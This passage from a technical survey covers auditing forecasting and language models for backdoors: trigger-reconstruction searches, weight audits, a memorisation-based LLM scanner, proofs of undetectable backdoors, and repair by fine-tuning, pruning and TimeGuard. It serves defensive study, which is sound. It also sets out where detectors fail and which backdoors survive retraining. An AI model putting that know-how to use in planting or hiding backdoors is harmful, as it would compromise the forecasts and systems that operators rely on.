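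Irregular triggers were not necessarily harder to recover. The organisers generated trigger 19 as a random, rapid oscillation to test whether teams could recover a pattern that nobody would guess. Shotte recovered it with an error of 0.007, and Marzetta's error was close to that. ESA Sports did worse, mainly because their final smoothing removed the trigger's rapid changes. Smoothing helps recover the kinds of shapes people tend to draw, but attackers have no reason to limit themselves to those shapes.

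Model 37 was the control, which had no trigger. Marzetta's search stopped without producing one. ESA Sports' search never settled on an answer, so the team set the values to zero by hand. The organisers gave the control a range of one billionth, so any visible value counted as a complete miss. A false trigger filling all 225 places would have added a penalty of 0.033 to a team's final score. Of the 217 teams, 170 got the control exactly right, but any team that left the answer blank would have done so.

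One control provides very little evidence about false alarms. Unlike in the competition, nearly every model an operator checks would be clean, and the operator would need to know how often the search finds a convincing trigger in a model that has none. The competition wasn't designed to measure this.

### What the searches took for granted

The entrants knew more than an auditor normally would, and different parts of their methods depended on different pieces of that knowledge.

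| Assumption | Steps that depend on it | Likely problem without it |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast echoes the trigger | The baseline's M, the winner's denominator, the replacement step | The search rejects the true trigger |
| The trigger lasts 75 steps | The size of the candidate | More searches, or uncertain timing |
| The trigger is always the same | Averaging over many windows and positions | No single pattern works everywhere |
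| There are only three channels | Trying shapes in different channel combinations | Too many combinations |

Unknown length is probably the easiest of these problems to manage. An auditor could repeat the search for several lengths, or use a candidate longer than any likely trigger and hope that the extra values shrink to zero. The second option makes the trigger's timing harder to determine. Even in the competition, teams struggled to position triggers correctly when their values were close to zero at the edges, because several slightly shifted versions produced almost the same response.

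Extra channels are a bigger obstacle. Three channels allow seven combinations, while the 358 road sensors in PEMS03 allow more than 10^107. Testing each sensor with a spike would take only 358 trials, but it could miss a backdoor triggered by a pattern spread over several channels, such as BadTime's. Gradient descent could adjust a four-step pattern on all 358 sensors at once, which is only 1,432 values. However, it works best from a good starting shape, and Marzetta's list of starting shapes relied on trying different channel combinations.

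A model may also contain more than one trigger. When Wang and colleagues planted nine triggers for the same label in a traffic-sign classifier, each run of their search found only one, and they needed three rounds of finding and removing triggers to disable all nine. A search on a forecasting model might likewise return only the trigger with the strongest echo, but the competition did not test this, since each altered model had exactly one trigger.

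The two best methods could be run without a clean reference model, because their loss functions compare the suspect model's own forecasts with and without the candidate trigger. Interpreting the result is harder. A search for patterns that the model repeats in its forecasts could find many false triggers in a clean foundation model that copies from its context. An auditor would still have to rule this out by testing a reference model or inserting other shapes of similar size.

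Running time also grows with the size of the model. TimesFM-3 has about 26 times as many weights as the ESA model. If running time rose in proportion, the winning search would take about seven and a half hours for one length and one set of three channels. That estimate is probably too low, because a transformer applies its weights to every patch. Better search methods could reduce the time a great deal. In one TrojAI round on object detectors, existing methods needed 50 hours per model on average, but the time limit was ten minutes. Reese and colleagues report that the Purdue team cut the time to a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the most promising parts of each image.

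Some model designs also rule out gradient-based search. The original Chronos, for example, has no usable gradient, so an auditor would have to rely on evolutionary search or trial and error.

### When the target does not resemble the trigger

The assumption that the forecast echoes the trigger matters most. Suppose a trigger of size 0.1 produces a false peak of size 0.5 with an unrelated shape. The change in the forecast then differs from the trigger by about 0.51, and the winner's loss for the true trigger is about −1.2. The poor echo in the earlier example had a lower loss, −1.6, so the search would rank it above the true trigger. The replacement step would fail completely, because it would replace the trigger with the false peak, and the model has no planted response to that peak.

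Dropping the echo terms and searching for any strong effect doesn't solve the problem, because the search might find an adversarial perturbation instead of the trigger, and such perturbations can steer even a clean model.

*Defending Deep Regression Models against Backdoor Attacks* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2024) addresses a similar difficulty in models that estimate a person's gaze direction or head angle from a photograph. These outputs are continuous, so there is no list of targets to test. The researchers adapted Wang and colleagues' method by letting the search choose the target as well as the trigger. The adapted method had an AUC of 0.379 across four types of attack, which is worse than chance.

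DRMGuard looks for a small change that makes the model give nearly the same answer for every photograph, whatever that answer is. On the same models, it reached an AUC of 1.000. It also uses the direction of the values in the model's last hidden layer relative to the output weights, which is nearly the same for all triggered photographs but varies widely among ordinary ones. In a test without this second clue, the method flagged all 20 models, ten of which were clean. The full method's accuracy ranged from 70% to 100% across four datasets, each tested with ten clean and ten altered models.

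This suggests a way to search for a target pattern that isn't an echo. If the pattern always has the same shape, an auditor could look for an addition to the input that makes the forecasts for very different windows agree in certain channels and steps. For a target like BackTime's, which starts from the last reading before the trigger, the auditor would first have to subtract that reading. The idea seems reasonable but untested, and forecasts of 1,200 values can agree by accident in far more places than gaze directions, which have only two values each.

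For language models, the Purdue team looked for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and Reese and colleagues explain that an altered model given the first token of a planted response tends to supply the rest. The team could therefore try each possible first token and check whether the model continued with suspicious certainty. The average AUC was 0.98 on 125 models. This method would be hard to apply to a forecaster like TimesFM-3, which produces all its future values in a single pass.

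### Triggers that change with the input

Every search in the competition looked for one set of values to add to any window. BackTime and the attack from *Beyond Immediate Activation* instead calculate each trigger from the readings just before it, and the second attack also varies the delay between channels. Averaging over many windows, which helped greatly in the competition, might therefore blur or cancel the trigger. The varying delays would also interfere with any loss that measures the response at a fixed position in the forecast.

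An auditor would need to reconstruct the rule that produces the triggers. Du and colleagues did this for photographs with DRMGuard, which trains a small network to generate a separate change for each picture. It was 95% accurate on one gaze dataset for both fixed triggers and triggers that varied with the picture. However, the method assumed that every trigger led to the same output, and an attack that varies both the trigger and the position of the target pattern breaks that assumption.

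Reese and colleagues list similar weaknesses after four years of TrojAI rounds. The approach assumes a small, consistent trigger, needs a lot of computing power and careful tuning, and works poorly on triggers that look like normal data. The last weakness matters for telemetry and load data, where an ordinary manoeuvre or a brief dip in demand could serve as a trigger.

### Follow-up work

Kotowski and colleagues describe their competition as an initial step and propose harder versions. These would use backdoors made with BackTime or BadTime, several triggers per model, varying delays, and targets with a more complex relation to the trigger. They also suggest including many more models or setting a strict limit on computing time, which would rule out exhaustive searches.

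The third competition in the series, whose winners the organisers planned to announce at the 2026 event EASi, instead asks entrants to remove backdoors from object-detection models used to spot space debris. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published an attempt to reconstruct a BackTime or BadTime trigger, or to run any of these searches on a time-series foundation model. The ESA models, data and code remain public and the competition still accepts late entries, so researchers can at least compare new methods with the 2025 results.

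## Limits of auditing weights

A trigger search works only if the auditor guesses roughly what the backdoor looks like. Other audits look for traces of tampering in the weights or the model's internal behaviour. They need fewer assumptions about the attack but usually require something a forecasting operator lacks, such as a clean copy of the same model or hundreds of other models known to be clean or backdoored.

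### Comparing a model with a clean reference

The simplest weight audit subtracts a reference model's weights from the suspect model's. If the two files should be identical, any difference warrants investigation, though comparing hashes would detect it with less work. Subtraction is more useful for a fine-tuned model, but legitimate fine-tuning also changes the weights, so the auditor has to know what those changes look like.

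Researchers in IARPA's TrojAI programme tried to learn this from examples. As Reese and colleagues describe, they subtracted a reference model from each suspect model, rescaled the weights, and selected up to 1,000 weights that best separated clean models from backdoored ones. They then used logistic regression on those weights to estimate the probability that a model had a backdoor. The table gives the method's AUC with and without the reference model.

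| Models tested | With reference | Without reference |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection (round 10) | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Image recognition (round 11) | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Object detection (round 13) | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Simulated agents (round 14) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering (round 15) | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Simulated agents (round 16) | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The reference helped in three rounds and made little or no difference in the others. In round 13 the method did no better than chance, although another team's detector reached 0.93 on the same task.

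Comparing models weight by weight also requires a reference that shares an ancestor with the model being audited. The units in a hidden layer can appear in any order without changing the model's output, so the comparison means little for two models trained separately from random starting values. To address this, the researchers sorted the values in each table of weights, which raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on small digit classifiers trained from scratch. On models fine-tuned from a shared ancestor, sorting discarded useful information about position, and the AUC for one image-recognition design fell from 1.00 to 0.80.

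An operator who downloads a republished Chronos-2 can get a suitable reference from Amazon if the republisher recorded which version it started from. Amazon's own release has no independent clean copy. An operator whose subcontractor updates a model can compare the new version with the old one, but this only helps if the old one was clean.

### Detectors trained on many models

Hossain and Oates (2022), in *Backdoor Attack Detection in Computer Vision by Applying Matrix Factorization*, look for patterns across a whole collection of models. Factorising a table of weights means writing it as a product of simpler tables. Their method has four steps:

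1. Random projection condenses each layer's weights into 2,000 numbers, so that layers of different sizes become comparable.
2. Principal component analysis reduces each model's layers to a few rows that keep 90% of the variation.
3. Independent vector analysis writes each reduced table X as A · S. The rows of S are patterns that are as independent as possible within one model but related to the matching patterns in the other models.
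4. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, uses S to classify the model as clean or backdoored.

They trained 450 digit classifiers, half of them with a backdoor that made them classify a 0 as a 9 when a small white patch appeared. The backdoor detector, trained on 400 of these models, had an AUC of 0.91 on the other 50. When trained on 144 object detectors from TrojAI and tested on another 144, it had an AUC of 0.89. It took 145 seconds on the digit classifiers, compared with 1,346 seconds for Wang and colleagues' trigger search.

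All the backdoored digit classifiers had the same design, trigger and target, so that test doesn't show whether the detector would recognise an unfamiliar backdoor. The object detectors were more varied, and *Advancing Security in AI Systems* (2024), a follow-up that combines several factorisations, found that the mixture of attack types made backdoors harder to detect in a few of them. Hossain and Oates expected their method to extend easily to models that process sequences, but nobody appears to have tried it on a forecaster.

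Simpler features can work about as well. One TrojAI team trained a classifier on the minimum, maximum, average and similar statistics of each table of weights. Reese and colleagues report that its AUC was between 0.95 and 0.99 in five of seven rounds, but 0.75 on object detectors and 0.72 in the last of three rounds on malware detectors.

Weight audits tended to perform worse as models grew. A backdoor stands out in a small model that needs all its capacity for its main task, but is harder to detect in a large model with a simple task, which has many spare weights. A foundation model fine-tuned to forecast one utility's load probably has this spare capacity.

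Another TrojAI team found a test that doesn't require a collection of models. In many image classifiers, the final layer has one row of weights per class, and the row for the attacker's chosen class tends to have an unusually large sum because the model has to assign inputs of every kind to that class. A forecaster's final layer produces values for future steps, so there is no similar reason for one row to stand out.

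| Audit | What the auditor needs | Whether a forecasting operator has it |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a reference | A clean model with the same design and ancestry | Often for a republished model, rarely for a publisher's original |
| Factorisation or weight statistics with a trained detector | Many clean and backdoored models of a similar design | No, unless someone trains them |
| Outlier test on the final layer | The weights of a suitable classifier | No, because a forecaster has no classes |

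An auditor could start with the ESA competition's public models, but would have to add clean ones because 44 of the 45 have a backdoor. These models would also help only with auditing models of the same design. For Chronos-2, storage would not be an obstacle, since 400 adapters of 4.6 MiB each take up about 1.8 GiB. Training the adapters would take more resources, and the auditor would have to decide which backdoors to plant.

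Some evidence suggests that a detector can generalise from a small collection of models. On classifiers of clothing images, the TrojAI method with sorted weights had an AUC above 0.95 after training on 20 models, and up to 0.99 when the test models had a different trigger from the training models. However, these tests covered only tiny networks and two kinds of trigger.

### What TrojAI found about detectors in general

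The programme's evaluators also ran detectors on models from other rounds. One team's entries did well on the image classifiers of round 4 but poorly on those of rounds 2 and 3. Another team's entries transferred better as the programme went on. Detectors worked fairly well on new model designs and source datasets, but they were very sensitive to details such as learning rate, training length and trigger type. The operator of a downloaded model usually doesn't know these details.

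Most rounds included only backdoors that worked reliably. The evaluators later tried weaker ones, which lowered the median AUC on question-answering models only slightly, by less than 0.05. On large language models, four detectors had scored a perfect 1.00 in the original round. When they were tested on a set that included 12 models with weaker backdoors, their scores varied widely, and the worst was roughly at chance. The ESA competition also left out weak backdoors, so its results don't measure how well its searches would find them.

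Natural backdoors in clean models caused false alarms. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining detectors from one team, which suggests that different methods produce different errors.

One of the more successful methods for auditors with little data was to train several "student" models to imitate the suspect model, then test statistically for discrepancies between them. This could suit a forecasting operator, who has plenty of clean records and can train students on the suspect model's forecasts. If those records contain no trigger, the students have no examples of the backdoor to learn from. But the students would also differ from the original for harmless reasons, and Reese and colleagues list no forecasting models among those tested.

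### Microsoft's scanner for language models

In February 2026, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that needs no reference model, collection of examples or knowledge of the attack (*The Trigger in the Haystack*). It recovers triggers by looking for candidates in text that the model has memorised, which is much quicker than searching all possible inputs.

The scanner first gives the model only the markers that come before a user's message and lets it continue under 510 settings. Backdoored models often reproduce the poisoned examples from their training. On average, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of these outputs, depending on the model and the attack. The scanner then collects recurring fragments and cuts them into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens.

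It gives each candidate a score, and a lower score is more suspicious. For backdoors with a fixed output, the score is

L = 0.2 · A + 0.6 · E + 0.2 · D

- A is the average attention that the rest of the prompt pays to the candidate. Attention measures how strongly one token draws on another. In backdoored models, the trigger's tokens draw on one another while the rest of the prompt largely ignores them.
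- E is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the next few tokens, with penalties for stopping early or repeating one token. A trigger that forces a fixed answer makes the output almost certain.
- D is a scaled log-probability of the model's usual answer once the candidate is present. It falls when the candidate makes that answer unlikely.

Finally, the scanner tries the ten best candidates on ordinary prompts and checks whether any changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a backdoor. A candidate doesn't have to match the trigger exactly. In one small model, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, though backdoors in other models were harder to activate.

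The researchers tested 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights, 45 of which they had made themselves. In 41 of the models, the trigger produced a fixed hostile sentence, and the scanner detected 36 of these, or 88%. The other six wrote insecure code when triggered, and the scanner detected five. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is small. A scanner with a false-alarm rate of 20% would still raise none on 13 clean models about one time in 18.

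The test conditions also made detection easier. Half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, and each attack used one fixed phrase as its trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response and may miss triggers planted to identify a model's owner. It recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

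Later tests found cases where the approach fails. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) ran the scanner on 18 poisoned models that misbehave whenever they get a certain kind of task. The scanner drew out the bad behaviour but found no trigger, because no particular phrase activates these models. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested only the idea that backdoored models reveal their poisoned data. A model with a different backdoor wrote 512 texts without a prompt, and one of them was related to the backdoor.

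Researchers who study language models can now measure such failures on a large scale. *ToxScreen* (2026) provides about 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion weights and scores each defence on whether it recovers the trigger. The ESA competition's 45 models are the nearest equivalent for forecasting.

### Whether a forecaster gives the same signals

Memorised training data is the hardest signal to reproduce in forecasting models, because a forecaster like TimesFM-3 always gives the same quantiles for the same input, whereas an auditor can sample thousands of different texts from a language model.

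Such a model may still have learned something about when triggers occur, because slicing a poisoned series into windows sometimes puts the trigger in the part the model learns to predict. But a model trained for low average error forecasts a compromise between the outcomes that followed similar contexts. If a 20-megawatt bump followed one in 100 of those contexts, a model that minimises squared error would add only 0.2 megawatts to its forecast, and one that minimises absolute error would add nothing. The original Chronos is a better candidate for revealing a trigger because it draws possible futures at random. An auditor could give it many neutral contexts and look for shapes that recur often, but these would include ordinary daily load curves.

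Only some forecasters have attention layers. N-HiTS, the architecture of the ESA models, has none. TimesFM-3 has them, but it reads patches of 32 steps, so a 4-step trigger would usually occupy a small part of one patch, leaving no separate trigger tokens to examine. A 75-step trigger like those in the competition would span at least three patches and might show the pattern.

A closer counterpart to the drop in entropy exists in models that forecast a range, where a trigger that fixes the output should narrow the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles. An auditor might find that one pattern cuts the width of a substation's forecast range from 8 megawatts to 1 on many days. But a genuine sign of a planned shutdown could do the same. A backdoor that only adds a bump to the normal forecast might leave the width unchanged, and a model that outputs single values has no range to measure.

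A change from the usual output is also a sign of a backdoor in forecasting models. Searches in the ESA competition already measured this change, but adversarial perturbations can cause it too. Tolerance for inexact triggers also seems to be a sign in these models, judging by how the ESA and traffic backdoors responded to altered triggers.

A forecasting version of the scanner could therefore keep much of the scoring but would need a new source of candidates. This is a serious gap, because the leaked text makes the search manageable in language models.

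### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tools may not catch every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the attacker's secret key. Such a test can tell a backdoored model from an honest one only negligibly better than a coin toss.

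The black-box version concerns an auditor who can choose inputs and see outputs but can't look inside the model. It applies to any machine-learning model and assumes that nobody can efficiently forge digital signatures. The backdoored model behaves normally unless its input contains a valid signature made with the attacker's key. An auditor who found an input that triggers the backdoor by testing would have forged a signature, which the assumption rules out. But someone who can read the model's program might notice the step that checks signatures.

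The white-box version holds even against an auditor who has the weights, the design and the training data, but it covers far fewer models. It applies to certain methods in which the training program draws a set of random features and then learns how much weight to give each one. The attacker interferes only with the random draw. For one such method, the proof assumes that it is hard to solve continuous learning with errors, a problem closely related to the lattice problems behind some newer forms of encryption. Some published backdoors leave nothing abnormal in the weights alone.

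For forecasting, the black-box result matters most to customers of hosted services. Even there, a signature is a fragile trigger because it has to reach the model digit for digit. For example, ESA's averaging of telemetry into 10-minute steps would probably destroy a signature inserted into the raw readings. The white-box result doesn't apply to Chronos-2 or TimesFM-3, whose developers trained all the layers together.

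*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on attackers. It applies when an attacker can influence training only through the labels on poisoned examples, and the training successfully teaches the model which inputs count as triggered. A defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can then run the same training and learn the same rule. If the attacker's model misses 5% of triggered inputs and reacts to 1% of ordinary ones, the defender's copy should have about the same error rates. The attacker therefore cannot use this method to teach a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with this result.

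The proof doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights, tamper with the randomness of training or optimise the poisoned inputs themselves. BackTime optimises its triggers, so the result may not apply to it. The defender must also already have examples of triggered inputs, and an operator investigating a single false forecast might have only one. The theorem concerns recovering the trigger rule, which is a different task from detecting whether a model has a backdoor.

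### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) reply in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes weaken or remove a backdoor without detecting it. Their methods need only black-box access to the model. They depend on the true relationship between inputs and correct answers, which the attacker can't change.

Suppose the correct answer is always twice the input, and a backdoored model returns 100 when the input is 3. A defender who wants the answer for 3 picks a random number, say 5, adds it to 3, and runs the model on 8 and 5 instead. The model returns 16 and 10, and their difference is 6, the correct answer. The defender never gives the model the input 3, so the backdoor isn't triggered. If the model is wrong on at most 1% of random inputs, this procedure gives the right answer at least 98% of the time. Repeating it with new random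 numbers and taking the most common answer makes errors rarer.

Electricity demand and spacecraft telemetry don't follow such a simple rule. Adding a random series to a load curve produces an input unlike the training data, and even a clean model may forecast badly on it. To use this defence, an operator would need to know an exact relationship between the forecasts for different inputs, and nobody appears to have established a suitable one for these data.

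The 2022 theorem therefore doesn't show that attacks like BackTime or BadTime are undetectable in trained forecasters, and the replies to it don't show that an operator can find or neutralise them.

### What a clean audit result means

The more often an audit catches backdoors, the more a clean result should reassure an operator. Suppose, using invented rates, that 100 of 10,000 downloadable models have a backdoor and that an audit wrongly flags 5% of clean models. Of the 9,900 clean models, 9,405 pass. The table shows what a pass means for three detection rates.

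| Detection rate | Backdoored models that pass | Clean models that pass | Chance of a backdoor after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 9,405 | 0.21% |
| 40% | 60 | 9,405 | 0.63% |
| 5% | 95 | 9,405 | 1.00% |

Before the audit, the chance of a backdoor was 1%. An audit that catches 80% of backdoors reduces it to about a fifth of that. One that catches 5% changes nothing, because it flags backdoored models no more often than clean ones. The general rule is

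odds after a pass = odds before × (1 − detection rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

A flag from an audit is a reason to investigate further, but it isn't conclusive either. At the 80% detection rate, the audit flags 80 backdoored models and 495 clean ones, so only about 14% of flagged models have a backdoor.

An audit's detection rate can vary by attack. It might catch 80% of backdoors like those its developers studied but only 5% of others. A second audit helps if its errors differ from the first's. If it had the same 80% detection and 5% false-alarm rates, and its errors were independent of the first audit's, the chance of a backdoor in a model that passed both would be about 0.04%, down from 0.21% after one audit. If it missed the same 20 backdoored models as the first, the chance would stay at about 0.2%.

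A clean result therefore means that the audited file is less likely to contain the kinds of backdoor that the audit has caught in similar models. Nobody appears to have measured detection rates for backdoors in time-series foundation models, so an operator cannot yet say how much less likely. Some backdoors become active only after fine-tuning, so an operator who adapts a model after a clean audit needs to audit it again.

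## Whether further training removes a backdoor

An operator who can't rule out a backdoor might hope to train it away. The chances depend on how the operator uses the model.

Operators usually run downloaded time-series foundation models without further training, which leaves any backdoor intact. Fine-tuning on local records to improve the forecasts changes the weights, so it may also weaken a backdoor. Fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter leaves the original weights unchanged, so the adapter can counteract a backdoor but not remove it. Operators can also train specifically against backdoors, either by repairing a finished model or by training a new one with a method that ignores suspicious data.

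With no backdoored copy of Chronos, TimesFM or Moirai to test, the evidence comes mainly from small forecasters and from image and language models.

### Why clean data can leave a backdoor intact

Training changes a weight only if the change would reduce the error on the training data. Clean data contains no triggers, so a backdoor causes no errors on it that training could correct.

A simplified model shows the effect. Suppose a load forecast is

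forecast = w · x + v · max(0, s − 5)

The first term is the ordinary forecast from recent load x. In the second, s measures how closely the recent readings match the trigger. It never exceeds 3 on clean data and reaches 6 when the trigger is present. If v is 20, the trigger adds 20 megawatts to the forecast. Each training step changes v in proportion to the forecast error multiplied by max(0, s − 5), which is zero on clean data. Fine-tuning on years of clean local data can therefore improve w while leaving v at exactly 20.

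In real networks, many weights serve both ordinary forecasts and the backdoor, so adjusting them for one can disturb the other. Some training programs also shrink all weights slightly at each step, which would gradually reduce unused ones. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how much of a backdoor survives.

*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes a language-model backdoor that fully survived fine-tuning. It lets an attacker extract the data that a later user fine-tunes on, and it worked better as the user trained longer, from one pass through the data to ten. According to the paper, the instruction that triggers the backdoor is very different from the user's data, so training on that data barely affects the model's response to it. *Dormant Backdoor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until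 you customize the model* describe research on image-model backdoors that can stay inactive until the recipient adapts the model.

### Repairing a finished forecaster

Researchers commonly try three repairs. Pruning switches off the parts of the network that are least active on clean data, on the theory that the backdoor uses them. Fine-pruning prunes the network, then fine-tunes it on clean data. Neural attention distillation (NAD) fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean data to serve as a teacher, then trains the suspect model to match the teacher's internal activity.

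Xiang and colleagues tested pruning, fine-tuning and fine-pruning against their own attack, BadTime. The customer in their outsourced-training scenario still had the original clean data and used between 5% and 50% of it for the repair. They measured success as

removal rate = (A_after − A_before) / (A_clean − A_before)

A_before and A_after are the attack errors before and after the repair, and A_clean is the distance between a clean model's forecast and the target pattern. If A_before is 0.34, A_after is 0.56 and A_clean is 0.78, the removal rate is 50%.

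The table shows average removal rates for one forecaster, TimesNet. ETTh1 and ETTm1 contain hourly and quarter-hourly readings from electricity transformers.

| Data | Repair | 5% of data | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | Fine-tuning | 52.0% | 65.4% | 80.5% | 88.8% |
| ETTh1 | Fine-pruning | 67.9% | 75.4% | 86.5% | 96.3% |
| ETTm1 | Fine-tuning | 18.0% | 28.9% | 57.1% | 85.7% |
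| ETTm1 | Fine-pruning | 53.5% | 69.4% | 81.0% | 98.2% |
| Weather | Fine-tuning | 19.5% | 34.2% | 65.5% | 94.5% |
| Weather | Fine-pruning | 20.5% | 30.0% | 47.9% | 62.0% |

Pruning alone removed only 12% to 34% of the backdoor's effect, even though it switched off 90% of the channels in the network's last block. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to having built the trigger from stretches of real data, so the network processes it with parts it also uses for ordinary inputs.

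Fine-tuning came close to removing the backdoor only when it used half of the training data. Using that much data takes time and computing power, and it repeats much of the work the customer outsourced. The recipient of a foundation model may have plenty of local data, but that data is not a sample of what the developer trained on, so these percentages don't apply directly.

On clean data, the repaired models' errors all stayed within 0.05 of the clean model's, whether or not the backdoor was gone. An operator's usual accuracy tests therefore won't show whether fine-tuning worked, and an operator who doesn't know the trigger can't calculate the removal rate either.

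How well a repair works also depends on how it is carried out. *TARE* (2026) applied fine-tuning with the settings of BackdoorBench, a public benchmark for image classifiers. The average attack success rate fell to 1.5% on the benchmark's own backdoored models but was still 36.9% on models that the researchers had backdoored themselves. Their version of NAD at first removed none of 14 backdoors, because the teacher had been fine-tuned too gently and still had the backdoor. With a better teacher, NAD removed 13. Their first version of fine-pruning was also faulty, because the fine-tuning step filled the pruned channels back in.

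*Gradient Norm-based Fine-Tuning for Backdoor Defense in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) found that a specialised method for removing backdoors also tended to do worse with less clean data, mainly because the repaired model became less accurate on ordinary recordings.

### Thirteen defences on forecasting models

The broadest test on forecasters is the TimeGuard study, which Nguyen and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They adapted 13 defences from classification, replacing accuracy with forecast error and making as few other changes as possible. Three look for triggers while a model is in use, and the other ten act before, during or after training.

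The researchers attacked three forecasters (FEDformer, SimpleTM and TimesNet) on three datasets, which cover road traffic (PEMS03), weather and electrical transformer readings (ETTm1). The main attacks were BackTime and a fixed random trigger. The table gives average results on PEMS03. A defender wants a high attack error and a low clean error.

| Defence | What it does | Attack error, fixed trigger | Attack error, BackTime | Clean error, BackTime |
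|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17.8 | 14.2 | 17.6 |
| Spectral | Removes outlying windows before training | 18.4 | 15.2 | 18.7 |
| TED | Removes windows that the network's layers process unusually | 20.1 | 14.0 | 18.6 |
| TED++ | Refines TED's test for outliers | 19.2 | 14.5 | 18.6 |
| ABL | Finds windows the model learns quickly, then unlearns them | 19.1 | 14.5 | 18.8 |
| ESTI | Separates windows by training error and isolates suspicious ones | 17.2 | 15.9 | 19.2 |
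| PDB | Plants the defender's own backdoor during training | 54.7 | 22.4 | 19.0 |
| Fine-tuning | Continues training on clean windows | 30.9 | 18.2 | 18.9 |
| Fine-pruning | Prunes, then fine-tunes | 31.6 | 19.7 | 18.7 |
| NAD | Trains the model to match a fine-tuned teacher | 26.8 | 18.2 | 18.6 |
| IMS | Generates possible triggers and masks weights that respond | 17.7 | 14.4 | 18.4 |

Fine-tuning weakened the BackTime attack less than the attack with a fixed random trigger. BackTime's attack error rose from 14.2 to 18.2, while the fixed trigger's rose from 17.8 to 30.9. This result fits poorly with the idea that a trigger survives best when it looks unlike the clean data, since the random trigger should then have survived better.

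PDB was the best of the adapted methods. The defender adds a known pattern to some training inputs and a small known amount to the target values that follow. During use, the defender adds the same pattern to every input and subtracts the known amount from the forecast, so that the defender's backdoor competes with the attacker's. Nguyen and colleagues set the length of the defensive pattern using the length of the attacker's trigger, which a real defender wouldn't know. They note that PDB gets substantially worse without this information.

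The four methods that clearly helped, PDB, fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD, all need some windows that the defender knows to be clean. Fine-tuning and NAD used 5% of the training windows, or roughly 785 two-hour windows in PEMS03. Finding even this many may be difficult because tampering with time series is hard to see.

The averages also hide large differences. The next table shows the attack error before and after fine-tuning for each forecaster.

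| Forecaster | PEMS03, fixed trigger | PEMS03, BackTime | Weather, BackTime |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEDformer | 15.0 → 48.6 | 10.8 → 17.8 | 8.0 → 69.5 |
| SimpleTM | 19.0 → 23.9 | 9.1 → 13.3 | 15.3 → 17.0 |
| TimesNet | 19.4 → 20.3 | 22.7 → 23.5 | 24.4 → 66.8 |

Fine-tuning appeared to work against the fixed trigger on the PEMS03 traffic data mostly because of its effect on FEDformer. On TimesNet, it barely affected either backdoor in that data and made ordinary forecasts worse, with the clean error under BackTime rising from 19.5 to 23.0. On weather data, however, it moved TimesNet's forecasts far from the attacker's target. An operator can't predict from these results what fine-tuning would do to another model.

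### Why methods from classification struggle

Nguyen and colleagues identify two main reasons for the failures. One is that judging a whole window at once dilutes signs of tampering. BackTime alters about 107 of the 358 road sensors in PEMS03, so averaging over all channels shrinks a sign of tampering to about 30% of its size in the affected channels, and ordinary variation could easily hide it. The same dilution affects methods such as IMS, which try to reconstruct a trigger across all channels and produce a smeared version of it.

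The other reason concerns training loss, the error that training minimizes. ABL assumes that a model learns poisoned examples faster than clean ones, so that they can be identified by their unusually low loss early in training. Forecasters soon fit both kinds about equally well, and overlapping windows blur the difference further. If a window's context ends just before a trigger, the model must forecast both the trigger and the target pattern, with nothing in the context to predict them from. The attack therefore creates some windows that are easy to learn and others that are nearly impossible, and a defence that flags only the easy ones will misclassify many of them.

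### How TimeGuard selects its training data

TimeGuard, the method that Nguyen and colleagues propose, trains a forecaster on data that may be poisoned and needs no windows known to be clean. It decides separately for each channel which windows to trust. The training program still gives the model all channels as input, but calculates the error only where it trusts the continuation:

L = Σ m · ℓ / Σ m

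The sums run over all windows and channels. Here ℓ is the forecast error for one channel in one window, and m is 1 if TimeGuard marks that channel as trusted in that window and 0 if it doesn't. If an attacker has poisoned three of ten channels in a window, the model can still learn from the other seven.

The trusted pool starts small and grows during training:

1. A backward forecaster trains for ten passes. It reads each continuation in reverse and tries to reconstruct the context that came before it. BackTime trains the model to predict the target pattern from the trigger, but doesn't require the trigger to be predictable from the target pattern, so poisoned windows should be harder to reconstruct. TimeGuard keeps the 20% of windows with the lowest error in each channel.
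2. A neighbourhood test compares the shapes of windows in the same channel. Successful backdoors tend to rely on poisoned windows that closely resemble one another, so TimeGuard keeps the 20% that are least like their nearest neighbours.
3. The forecaster trains for ten passes on windows that passed both tests. If the tests were independent, only about 4% of windows would pass.
4. Over the next 90 passes, the pool grows from 20% to 50% of the windows in each channel. At each update, TimeGuard first selects the windows that least resemble the untrusted ones, then admits those with the lowest forecast error.

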